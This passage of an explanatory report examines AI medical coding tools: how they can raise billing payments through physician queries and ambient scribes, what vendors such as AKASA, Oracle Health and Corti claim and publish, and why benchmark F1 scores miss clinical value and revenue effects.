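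Companies that sell the tools say their products correct years of incomplete documentation (LaPointe, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026). A provider-side expert cited by the hospital finance association HFMA (2026) made the same argument about the March figures. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that both sides may be partly right, since many of the added diagnoses are real but some do not affect the patient's care.

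### How a tool can raise payments without a wrong code

BCBSA says the added secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software to find. Coding rules don't allow a coder to report anemia from a low hemoglobin result alone, and the code check in RAG-Coding removed this kind of error.

A tool can get the same code in a permitted way by detecting the low hemoglobin and sending the physician a query about whether the patient has a related diagnosis. If the physician writes "acute blood loss anemia" in the note, the coder has to report it. A benchmark would count the code as correct because it matches the note, and so would a coding audit that checked only the note. F1 against the note doesn't measure whether the diagnosis was clinically worth recording.

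Ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the physician's note, can have a similar effect because longer notes contain more conditions to code. One scribe vendor cited by Wennberg and colleagues advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and a coding-software vendor advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. These are marketing claims, and some of the money may come from faster work or from diagnoses that physicians used to leave out. Still, vendors sell these products partly on revenue, which tests of coding accuracy do not measure.

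### What vendors sell and what they publish

On October 2, 2026, AKASA launched software that codes inpatient stays without human involvement. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software takes under 90 seconds per stay, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a human coder. AKASA says its models process about one in ten US hospital discharges. That share doesn't measure how many stays AKASA codes without human coders, because its earlier product reviewed bills that people had already coded.

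AKASA also says that blinded third-party evaluations found its software equal to or better than expert coders at choosing the DRG and principal diagnosis, capturing quality-of-care data, and marking which conditions the patient had on admission. These are more useful measures for a hospital than micro-F1 because the DRG and principal diagnosis largely determine payment. The summary of the claim doesn't name the evaluator or give any scores or the number of charts, so readers can't tell how large the margin was or who set the reference answers.

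The evaluations covered types of stay that make up 65% to 85% of a hospital's inpatient volume. The remaining 15% to 35% probably include many of the unusual cases, for which trained models have the fewest examples. AKASA fine-tunes a separate model for each health system, so the models should fit local records well, but they may also learn the kind of local habits that raise PLM-ICD's scores on Boston records.

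Oracle Health, where Gan and colleagues developed RAG-Coding, takes a more cautious approach in its product. Its assistant listens to an outpatient visit and suggests billing codes for the physician's services, which the clinician approves or edits before submission, as Pennic reports in *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (2026). The company says the assistant has saved US physicians more than 400,000 hours in nearly two years, but that figure is for writing notes, not coding. RAG-Coding's results also provide little evidence about the product, because Gan and colleagues tested diagnosis codes from hospital notes, while the assistant suggests charge codes from a conversation.

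Corti has published more detail than AKASA has, including Symphony's scores on private hospital data, but Corti ran those tests itself. Insurers publish little about their own automation. Chalker told CNBC that Blue Cross companies use AI to review claims and a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial. Whaley warned of an "administrative arms race" in which both sides pay for expensive software that has nothing to do with care.

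The AHA describes human validation as essential to sound coding, which is hard to reconcile with a product that codes complex stays without human review. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for the automation company Magical, told CNBC that she opposes fully autonomous coding because a diagnosis that enters a bill can become part of the patient's medical record. A wrong code can remain there after the payment dispute is settled. An ordering agent that later searches the record for the patient's conditions would retrieve the wrong code along with the correct ones and could not easily tell them apart.
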